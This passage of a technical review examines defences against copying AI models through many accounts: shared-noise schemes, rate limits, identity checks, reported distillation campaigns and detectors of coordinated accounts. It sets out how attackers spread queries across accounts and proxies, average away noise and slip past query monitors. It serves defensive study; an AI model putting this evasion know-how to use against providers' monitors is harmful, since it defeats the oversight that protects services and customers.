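The result is weaker in practice because real users ask different questions. If the copier's questions fall into N groups, the main term becomes 1/√(NT), with further terms for differences between questions in the same group and for uneven coverage of the groups. LADS therefore has a clear advantage only when N is much smaller than K, as when someone uses hundreds of accounts to copy one narrow skill. A copier who wants the model's general abilities would ask questions from many more groups, so the defence would hinder them less.

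The proof also assumes that similar questions produce similar answers when the random numbers are the same. That is doubtful for text, where one different token can change everything after it. Even identical questions might not get identical answers, because servers' arithmetic varies slightly.

### How well sharing worked

In the image tests, a copier with 50 accounts collected a million images from a generator, 20,000 per account. Diao and colleagues varied how much of the random noise the accounts shared, and set the probability of assigning a request to its correct group to the same value. The table shows the copies' FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

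| Noise shared, and requests grouped correctly | Copy of larger generator | Copy of smaller generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.50 | 9.39 |
| 70% | 9.20 | 9.75 |
| 90% | 21.09 | 22.67 |
| 100% | 29.80 | 25.94 |

Sharing had a large effect at 90% but very little at 70%, so for images the defence seems to need almost complete sharing and accurate grouping. A single ordinary user still received images about as good as without LADS.

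For text, Diao and colleagues used Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) to answer ten versions of each maths or programming question. Versions in the same group had a 70% chance of sharing a random seed. The last column shows how much of the gain from copying remained under LADS.

| Test and copy | Before copying | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
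| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5 | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

(These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives smaller gains under LADS for GSM8K.)

LADS reduced the value of the answers considerably, but every copy kept more than half of its gain. The theorem doesn't clearly explain these results, because the tests used 7,500 or 20,000 groups and only ten versions of each question. The tests also didn't include a copy trained on answers from a single account, which would show how much the additional accounts still helped.

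A copier who worked out how the service groups queries could arrange them so that fewer share random numbers. Diao and colleagues consider this very difficult, but accept that the difficulty doesn't guarantee security. No reply to the paper or independent test of LADS seems to have appeared, and Liu and colleagues' benchmark does not include LADS.

### What providers have announced

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said it was developing safeguards in its products, API and models to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. It did not explain how these safeguards would work, and none of the provider documents cited here confirms that a company now uses ADS, DOGe, trace rewriting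 or LADS.

Summarised reasoning is the countermeasure clearly in use. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini return a summary of the model's reasoning and leave its final answer unchanged. This restricts what customers see instead of adding noise to it, so they can't check the full reasoning behind an answer. Providers were already doing this in 2025, so Anthropic's announcement did not cause it.

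Allouah and colleagues found that even a copier who did not try to adapt gained some ability from commercial models' summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after further training, summaries and final answers could help a copy about as much as full reasoning. They told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about their findings before publishing, and suggest that defences covering whole batches of answers might work better than altering each answer separately.

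## Rate limits counted per account or over all accounts

Fresh noise, growing noise and altered text all protect less as one party collects more answers. Their protection therefore depends on the limits a service sets on its customers, and on whether it applies them to each account or to all accounts together.

### Limits on speed and limits on number

A per-minute limit slows an attack. If an attack needs N answers and each account can get r answers a minute, m accounts finish in N/(m × r) minutes. A lifetime cap limits the total number of answers the attacker can collect. If each account can get at most c answers to a question, m accounts can get at most m × c. The table shows both effects for a hypothetical attack that needs 10,000 answers.

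| Accounts | Time needed at 10 answers a minute each | Answers available with a cap of 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10,000 |
| 50 | 20 minutes | 50,000 |

Extra accounts help an attacker only if the service has not linked them. If the service knows that five accounts belong to one party, it can count their queries toward a single limit.

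A rate limit can work like a cap on total queries if the protected value soon becomes worthless. But a model's hidden dimension stays the same until the provider withdraws the model, so a rate limit loose enough for ordinary business use is unlikely to stop a patient attacker.

A lifetime cap on how often one question can be asked gives firmer protection, but the service has to recognise the question when someone rewords it. The cap also does not stop someone from asking different questions about the same value, as in the attack on TableBuilder. A lifetime cap on the total number of questions avoids both problems, but it eventually cuts off honest customers too.

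Carlini and colleagues measured the tokens an attacker pays for and the time their attacks take under a rate limit. Using more accounts reduces the time, but 10,000 answers cost about the same from one account as from fifty. Price therefore limits an attacker regardless of the number of accounts, although it was a weak limit for OpenAI's older models, whose hidden dimensions cost between $1 and $800 to find.

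### The units that providers use

The published limits of the main AI providers mostly control speed and spending. OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: preventing abuse such as deliberate overloading, sharing access fairly, and managing the load on its servers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives similar reasons and adds that the limits reduce accidental overspending. Google also cites fair use, abuse and performance. None of the three gives restricting what a customer can learn about a model as a reason.

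Other companies also count use by some unit of the customer's account. Microsoft does so for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes the same approach for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and *Usage limits* does so for the API of Mistral, a French developer.

| Provider | Unit of the rate limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation, and each project within it |
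| Anthropic | Organisation |
| Google (Gemini API) | Project |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Subscription, separately for each region and model |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Account, separately for each region and model |
| Mistral | Workspace |

None of these units is a person, or a party that controls several organisations. Some companies also set a limit on a larger unit. For example, Google announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* a monthly spending cap for a customer's entire billing account, which can cover several projects. In 2026, Microsoft began pooling some quotas across all of a subscription's regions, starting with two speech models.

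New customers often start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Google's higher tiers require a minimum amount of past spending and a waiting period after the first payment. These rules make opening many new accounts less useful to an attacker. But unlike a privacy budget, they may let a customer who has already received many answers get more of them faster.

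Monthly spending caps limit the number of answers, but only until the next month. A permanent cap would be hard to set fairly because an organisation may run an app for thousands of people, or may be one of several that a single person controls. OpenAI advises companies that build on its API to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. OpenAI applies its own rate limits to the company as a whole.

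### A cap on queries per prompt

Carlini and colleagues considered a cap that would protect one particular secret, the hidden dimension. Their attack needs more logits for each prompt than the model has dimensions. The API they studied returned five logprobs per request, so a cap of t/5 requests with biases for any one prompt would reveal at most t logits. If the real dimension is t or more, the attacker learns only that it is at least t. (The paper describes the cap as hiding dimensions of t or smaller, but by the logic of the attack it hides the larger ones.)

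The cap must not depend on the real dimension. Suppose a provider capped requests per prompt at a fifth of the dimension, which is 819 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Someone could count the requests before the first refusal, multiply by five and get 4,095. The provider could avoid this by, for example, setting one cap for all its models that is low enough for the smallest dimension it wants to hide.

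The service would also have to store every customer's queries to know how often each prompt had come up. It would have to count them across all accounts, because otherwise each new account would bring a new allowance for the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling queries this way could create significant privacy risks.

With a global count, many customers may send the same common prompt, such as a standard test question, and use up its allowance for everyone. Someone could also use it up deliberately, as with a shared privacy budget.

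Some of Carlini and colleagues' other proposals need no record of past queries. For example, a provider could replace biases with a list of tokens the model must not produce. The list would still serve some legitimate uses, and it would prevent the attack no matter how many accounts the attacker had.

### Measuring what a group could know

A provider can also measure what someone could learn by pooling the answers from several accounts. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) proposed a monitor that does this for models offered as an online service. They studied decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, the end point that gives the answer. Each leaf covers one region of the possible inputs.

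For each user and each leaf, the monitor records the smallest and largest value of every input feature in the user's queries. These bounds form a box inside the leaf's region. For each possible answer, the monitor calculates what share of that answer's regions the boxes fill in total. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to more common answers. The resulting percentage, called the extraction status, estimates how much of the model the user has learned. For a group, the monitor combines the members' boxes before calculating the shares.

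Kesarwani and colleagues tested this on decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial machine-learning platform. Ten simulated users each ran a known extraction attack at the same time. In one test, after 1,000 queries per user, the results were:

| Users pooling their answers | Total queries | Extraction status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 28% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 51% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 69% |

A monitor that checked each user separately and had a warning threshold of 50% would not give a warning for a user at 28%, even though three users together had already passed the threshold. Five users together knew only about two and a half times as much as one, probably because their queries partly covered the same regions.

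The monitor has no advance list of which users might be working together. Checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 users form more than 8 trillion groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore start with the user who knows the most and repeatedly add whoever increases the group's knowledge the most. Finding a group of five this way takes about 5,000 calculations.

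A high result does not prove collusion. Five honest customers with different needs can together cover much of a model, and the search selects the accounts that complement each other best. On a service with many customers, it would probably always find a group with a high extraction status. The measure is more useful for deciding how much noise or how low a cap the service needs than for deciding whom to block. Kesarwani and colleagues also suggest using it to price queries.

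The box method works only for inputs with continuous values, such as age or income. Kesarwani and colleagues' second method trains a new decision tree on the answers users received and measures how well it separates the classes in a set of test examples. Larger groups also scored higher on this measure. But both methods were for decision trees, and a language model has no small set of regions to cover. B4B's buckets are a rough equivalent for embeddings, but B4B counts them separately for each account. Counting the buckets a group of accounts has reached together would be closer to Kesarwani and colleagues' approach.

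### What a global log can reveal

Limits that cover all accounts reduce privacy, because how one customer is treated then depends on what others have asked. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on Blacklight, a defence for image classifiers.

Someone searching for an adversarial example typically sends many nearly identical images. The Blacklight defense stores a fingerprint of every image from every user and rejects any new image that closely resembles an earlier one, so spreading the images over several accounts doesn't help the attacker. But anyone can now send a copy of an image, and if the system rejects it, someone has almost certainly sent that image or a similar one before.

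Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with small photographs from CIFAR-10. They sent 1,000 images to the system as if they came from other users and held back another 1,000. They then submitted all 2,000 and used the rejections to determine correctly, for every image, whether the system had already seen it.

Someone can use the test to confirm a guess but not to read the log, because they need a copy of the image or something close to it. That could still be a serious leak for some services. For example, someone with a copy of a patient's scan could find out whether anyone had submitted it to a medical classifier.

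Blacklight is an especially clear case because a single earlier query changes the result. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a service could instead reject a query only after a random number of similar ones, but did not test this. This resembles adding noise to a count. One person's query changes the count by one, so the random threshold would have to vary by considerably more than one to hide it. A higher threshold would also let an attacker send more similar queries before the service rejected any.

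The same problem could affect limits on model extraction. Debenedetti and colleagues found that all existing systems that detect extraction from past queries kept a separate history for each user, so someone with several accounts could evade them. A shared history would fix this but could reveal other users' queries. Under Carlini and colleagues' cap per prompt, a customer refused earlier than expected would learn that others had sent the same prompt.

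A related leak affects tools that search a record of a language model's past outputs to check whether it wrote a given text. Anyone who can use such a tool can check whether the model gave someone else a particular answer.

Repeatable noise with a single secret key and the shared random numbers of LADS both treat all accounts alike without needing a shared log. The answers an account gets don't depend on other accounts' queries, so they reveal nothing about those queries. However, neither defence limits how many different questions a group of accounts can ask.

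### Making accounts more expensive

A provider can keep separate limits for each account and make accounts harder to get. If an attack needs N useful answers, each account can supply c of them, and each account costs a dollars, then the attacker pays about a × N/c dollars for accounts, on top of the price of the answers. For example, an attack that needs 50,000 answers requires 50 accounts if the cap is 1,000 answers per account. Those accounts cost $50 in total at $1 each, or $5,000 at $100 each. At $100 each, lowering the cap to 100 answers would raise the total to $50,000.

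Making accounts expensive works only if the service also caps the total number of queries per account. If it limits only the query rate, an attacker who can wait needs just one account and would pay for more only to finish sooner.

Identity checks make it more expensive, harder and riskier to open many accounts. OpenAI announced an identity check for organisations in April 2025. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use certain future models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Singh reported in *Business Standard* that OpenAI said the aim was to reduce unsafe use.

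The current rule is stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may get their access blocked. They have to show an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie. For some products, OpenAI also checks the business, and may ask for its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents.

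Anthropic introduced similar checks in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for verification when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine checks of its platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. Individuals need a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

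Verification can at most limit the accounts that have to go through it. At OpenAI, customers who fail verification can keep the access they already have, so it doesn't limit how many accounts someone uses for products that don't require it. Verification also shows only that a real person or business is behind an account, not that two verified accounts are used independently.

### Objections and evidence

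Many customers object to giving an AI company their identity documents. TechRadar described worries that Anthropic might use the data for other purposes. Anthropic denies this, saying it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and does not train models on it. A separate company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Verification can still connect an account's past questions to a legal name, which matters more if the provider keeps a long log of those questions.

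Verification can also exclude honest customers. OpenAI accepts IDs only from certain countries and rejects digital ones, and its staff cannot override a result or give further details. In the August 2025 forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complained of being denied access after passing the identity check, without an explanation or another chance. The developer added that no other AI provider required a government ID, which is no longer true. Anthropic allows several attempts and lets people contact the company if these fail.

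There is some evidence from other online services that stricter checks raise the price of fake accounts. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reported what sellers charged to get a fake account through a text-message check. The average price over a year was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attributed the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. The comparison does not separate the effect of the ID rules from that of SIM card costs.

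*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) studied the market for fake Google accounts for ten months. Sellers found cheap ways to pass Google's phone check, and the price of an account fell by 30% to 40%. Prices stayed down until Google penalised verifications from the phone companies that sellers abused most. This suggests that a check can affect prices, but that a provider has to keep updating it as sellers adapt.

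Both studies concern phone numbers, which are much easier to get in bulk than government IDs and matching selfies. The ID and selfie checks that AI companies now use should therefore raise the price of an account more than phone verification does, at least for products that require them. But no provider seems to have published figures on whether verification has reduced the number of accounts that one party can hold.

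## Detecting one party behind many accounts

Per-account limits protect a service only if it can tell which accounts one party controls. AI companies have recently reported campaigns in which one party used thousands of accounts.

### Documented campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers got access through proxy services, which resell AI models to people who can't or won't buy from the provider. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

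Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns. The table lists those for which it gives both the number of exchanges and the number of accounts.

| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ten days in June | Over 3 million | 273 |
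| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 850 for each of 3,500 accounts. The whole campaign probably used more accounts than that, because Anthropic also says that one of Alibaba's two main pools contained nearly 5,000. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other one.

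According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account sent only five or six requests a day on average, about as many as an ordinary user might.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time, but doesn't say how many accounts the campaign used. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. The May 2026 edition reports that some people now automate account registration to get around usage limits.

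The US government has made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai spread their requests over several providers and routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

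None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese government rejected the accusations, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the account data behind its claims. The advisory supports the general claims but not every figure.

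These distillation campaigns show that one party can get accounts in bulk. They all collected text for training, and none of the reports describes anyone averaging away noise, so they are not evidence that noise has failed anywhere.

This many accounts would make averaging much more effective. If 24,000 accounts each got ten answers to the same question, and the service added fresh noise to every answer, the mean would have about 1/490 of the noise in a single answer. In Boyle and colleagues' simulation, 400,000 answers were enough to defeat fresh noise on a language model's logits. That is 2.5% of the number of exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February.

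### Evidence that links accounts

A provider can look for a common owner by examining how people pay for, connect to and use their accounts (linkage evidence). It can also examine the content of their queries.

Anthropic relied heavily on linking accounts. The ones it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic also compared the timing of one campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers share this kind of information, since each may see only part of a campaign, and that they watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

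The content of requests can reveal a campaign even when each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any customer might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns. In the largest campaign, every request contained the same prompt, which would have made the requests easy to group.

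Linking accounts doesn't necessarily identify who is pooling the answers. The accounts in a proxy network share an operator but may serve many unrelated people. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a provider counted all of a network's queries towards one limit, it would treat competitors and ordinary customers as a single party.

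A provider can also miss someone who pools answers from accounts they never controlled, even if it links every account to its true owner. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network of accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require an identity check when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Its reports on these campaigns don't include the rates at which its systems miss campaigns or flag honest customers, and they can only cover the campaigns it found.

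Detection errors matter more if a provider changes the answers instead of banning the account. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google already has real-time defences that can make a copied model worse. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know.

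### A test using only the queries

A careful attacker can leave a provider with no evidence linking the accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what the provider could still learn from the queries alone.

The study used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as an account and developed the detectors on about a million messages, sent from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks in 2023 and 2024. Each test covered one week and included only accounts that had sent at least ten messages. Khilar then replaced 50 of these accounts with 50 from a simulated campaign. The campaign sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account, so none of its accounts stood out by volume.

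The monitor works in four steps:

1. It converts every query into an embedding and summarises each account's queries as a profile of topics.
2. It compares the profile with traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a topic popular with everyone doesn't count as unusual.
3. It looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way.
4. It gives the group a score and raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the top scores from past weeks without a campaign.

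The score compares how concentrated the group's queries are at two scales:

score = log(concentration on a broad topic) − log(concentration of near-identical queries)

A group scores highly if its members ask many different questions about one subject.

Khilar tested three versions of this monitor. The two-scale test uses the steps as described. Hollowed selection uses only the direction in which an account differs from normal, not how far, so one person who asks only about chemistry can't dominate the search. Multi-outlier selection scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. A simpler method, the volume scan, searches for topics that suddenly receive more queries.

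Repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same data can make it look better than it is, so Khilar fixed all the settings and then ran the detectors once on data from 17 later weeks, May to September 2024, that had not been used to design them. The campaign in the table sent questions from MetaMathQA, a large set of generated maths problems. The last two columns show how often the detectors raised an alarm about honest accounts that were evaluating the model with the questions from GSM8K, a standard maths test.

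| Detector | False alarms | Campaign caught | 10 honest testers flagged | 3 honest testers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Volume scan | 1.5% | 61% | 46% | 46% |

The three main detectors caught a plain campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. Results were similar with a second method of computing embeddings. Monitors that looked at each account separately caught at most 1% of campaigns, although Khilar ran them only on the earlier weeks. The detectors caught disguised campaigns less often, and they almost never caught some kinds.

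Detection also depended heavily on the campaign's subject. In the earlier weeks, the two-scale test caught 93% of campaigns that used MetaMathQA and 62% of those with programming questions, but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a collection of general requests. Ordinary users send general requests too, so such a campaign has no unusual topic to detect.

An alarm can help start an investigation, but it is less useful for ending a campaign because it misses most of the accounts. When the two-scale test raised an alarm in the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 6 to 16 of the campaign's 50 accounts (12% to 31%).

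Combining the two kinds of evidence worked much better. If the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts from linkage, it could use the content of the queries to find 96% to 100% of them. This test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for and could set an ideal threshold, so a real provider would probably find fewer.

### Why ordinary users set the limit

A monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will always find some, because honest users coordinate too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's programs may send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. To limit false alarms to 1% of weeks, a provider must set its threshold above the score of the highest-scoring honest group in the other 99%, so it catches only campaigns that score above that threshold.

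No cleverer test can avoid this if honest groups sometimes behave exactly as a campaign would. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and a test catches the campaign with probability p. The test can't distinguish the group from the campaign, so it also raises a false alarm with probability p in each of those weeks. Its overall rate of false alarms is then at least π × p. If the provider allows a rate of α,

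p ≤ α/π

If an honest group of accounts matches the campaign in one week out of five, no test with a false alarm rate of at most 1% can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time.

The honest testers in the table come close to this case. Like the campaign, they sent large numbers of maths questions, and two of the three main detectors flagged them about as often as the campaign. Khilar had expected the two-scale test to be especially good at recognising machine-generated questions, but in the earlier weeks it caught campaigns of human-written questions more often than generated ones (94% against 79%). The monitor detects groups that share an unusual topic, regardless of why they want the answers.

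A campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot may be the hardest to detect from its queries. If each account forwards real people's requests, they can follow the same pattern as other customers' requests. Khilar did not simulate this, and accounts that combine many people's conversations might still look unusual in other ways. Alibaba's campaign should have been far easier to find, because each account was very active and every request contained the same prompt.

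How strongly ordinary accounts move together also changes over time. Khilar measured this against accounts whose queries had been shuffled at random. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so a detection threshold that works in one period may not work in the next. Khilar recommends that providers measure this ratio on their own logs before relying on any such monitor.

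### Large services and slow alarms

The 50 simulated accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. Among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When Khilar repeated the tests with larger populations, every detector either missed most campaigns or raised too many false alarms when the simulated accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total.

This is a serious limitation for a large provider, because even a network of 24,000 accounts would be only 2.4% of a service with a million active accounts. But the tests gave every simulated account an ordinary level of activity, and some of the real campaigns were much more conspicuous.

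When a campaign's share is small, the main obstacle to detecting it seems to be finding the right accounts. The two-scale test caught every campaign at a 20% share but none at 0.5%. Yet when Khilar gave it the correct list of 50 accounts, their score was above the threshold every time. Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor had a similar problem, since there are too many possible groups for a service to check. Multi-outlier selection found 93% to 100% of plain campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts with an ideal threshold, but the best threshold a provider could set in practice produced a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks.

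At a false-alarm rate of 2% a week, a provider should expect about one false alarm a year. In the later weeks, a quarter of simulated 16-week periods without a campaign contained a false alarm. Khilar also tested a stricter rule that adds up evidence from week to week and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With it, the two-scale test typically needed three weeks to catch a plain campaign, instead of one.

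A weekly check can reduce what an attacker gains, but it still leaves them with a large part of it. Khilar trained a small language model on the collected answers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K started at 3.5% and rose by 8.8 percentage points with one week of queries, 12.7 points with three weeks, and 15.9 points with ten thousand queries, about six weeks' worth.

Campaigns that escaped every detector gained less. The best of them raised the small model's score by 4.4 points with 3,000 queries, 42% of the 10.4 points gained by a plain campaign of the same size. This result comes from one 360-million-parameter model, one test and two training runs, and some of the differences amount to only a few of the 400 test problems.

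The detection rates are uncertain too, because accounts in the same week are not independent. One detector raised no false alarms in 960 tests, but those tests covered only 24 weeks, and Khilar calculated that its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%. WildChat's data also come from a consumer chatbot rather than an API, and several people can share an internet address.

Khilar proposes a further test in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checks whether other accounts become busier. Alibaba's quick move to a second pool is the kind of reaction the provider would look for. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but 82% to 98% of the time it also flagged honest teams whose software switched accounts automatically. With twelve one-week periods, the test takes about three months,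 and any honest customer in the group gets slower service meanwhile.

### Judging each query by itself

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) proposes a detector that checks each query separately, without using the sender's identity. It doesn't need to link an attacker's accounts, so it doesn't matter how many the attacker has. The detector is designed for systems that detect intrusions into energy companies' computer networks.

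FlowGuard trains a model on legitimate inputs to estimate how probable any given input is, then blocks queries whose estimated probability is below a threshold. This should catch attackers who have no real data and generate artificial inputs to learn how a classifier behaves, because those inputs don't need to look realistic to be informative.

Schwarzer and colleagues compared it with two earlier detectors. PRADA examines the distances between one client's queries, and FDINet examines how the queries affect the classifier's internal calculations. MAZE and DisGUIDE are attacks that generate artificial inputs. The table shows the share of attack queries each detector caught when the queries came from one client and when they came from 100.

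| Detector | MAZE, 1 client → 100 | DisGUIDE, 1 client → 100 | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84% → 0% | 83% → 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 55% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 97% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 17% |

FlowGuard did equally well in both settings, as expected if it ignores identity. The comparison puts PRADA at a disadvantage because each attack had only 200 queries, so 100 clients would have sent just two each.

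For most services, 17% of honest queries is too many to flag. Suppose 1% of queries come from attackers. Out of 10,000 queries, FlowGuard would block about 97 of the 100 attack queries and about 1,680 honest ones, so roughly 95% of the queries it blocked would be honest. A stricter threshold might reduce this share, especially for DisGUIDE, whose queries FlowGuard separated almost perfectly from honest ones.

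The evidence is also narrow. Schwarzer and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of network traffic and ran each test once. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the detector could weaken it. The method also depends on the queries being artificial, so it would not recognise the distillation campaigns above if their questions resembled those of ordinary customers.

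This kind of detector is unsuited to averaging attacks, because each query can be ordinary and only the number of repetitions is unusual. The service has to remember earlier queries to notice the repetition.

### Would repeated questions be easier to spot?

Averaging away fresh noise requires many answers to the same question, so it should in principle be easier to detect than distilling a model, which calls for varied questions. A service can recognise identical questions by comparing short fingerprints of the text, without judging what the customer wants or which accounts belong together.

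Some evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test, Blacklight recognised every repeated image, even though the copies came from different users. But these were exact copies of photographs, and text is easier to alter without changing its meaning.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. Anthropic noticed variations of one prompt across hundreds of accounts, although that campaign was collecting training data. Khilar tested distillation campaigns, and the two-scale score would need changing to detect averaging. The score subtracts the concentration of near-identical queries because honest groups often send them, for example when a company's programs fill in the same template. Many accounts repeating one question could therefore get a low score.

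Honest customers also repeat queries, which limits detection here just as coordination limits it for distillation. Companies repeat standard test questions to compare models. Customers who use Chauvin and colleagues' method to check whether a provider has changed its model repeat one short prompt, and their queries would look the same as those of someone averaging away noise.

Larger attacks would also be easier to notice. In the earlier staff-records example, 62 answers were enough to find an exact count. If customers normally asked that question five times a day, 62 more would be obvious. But if they asked it 1,000 times a day, the daily number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, so 62 more would be only about two standard deviations above normal. The attack on logits that Boyle and colleagues simulated repeated each of 10,000 prompts 40 times. Forty copies of one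 prompt might go unnoticed, but 10,000 unusual prompts that each appear 40 times should stand out.

A service has less time to detect an averaging attack than to detect distillation. A weekly check like Khilar's would come too late to stop someone who needs only 62 answers, so the service would have to count repeated questions as they arrived.

Detecting repetition also helps least where the noise is already well designed. A service that can recognise a repeated question can add the same noise to the answer each time, without accusing anyone. Attackers can still ask different questions that depend on the same value, as in the attacks on TableBuilder and Diffix, and those questions needn't resemble each other.
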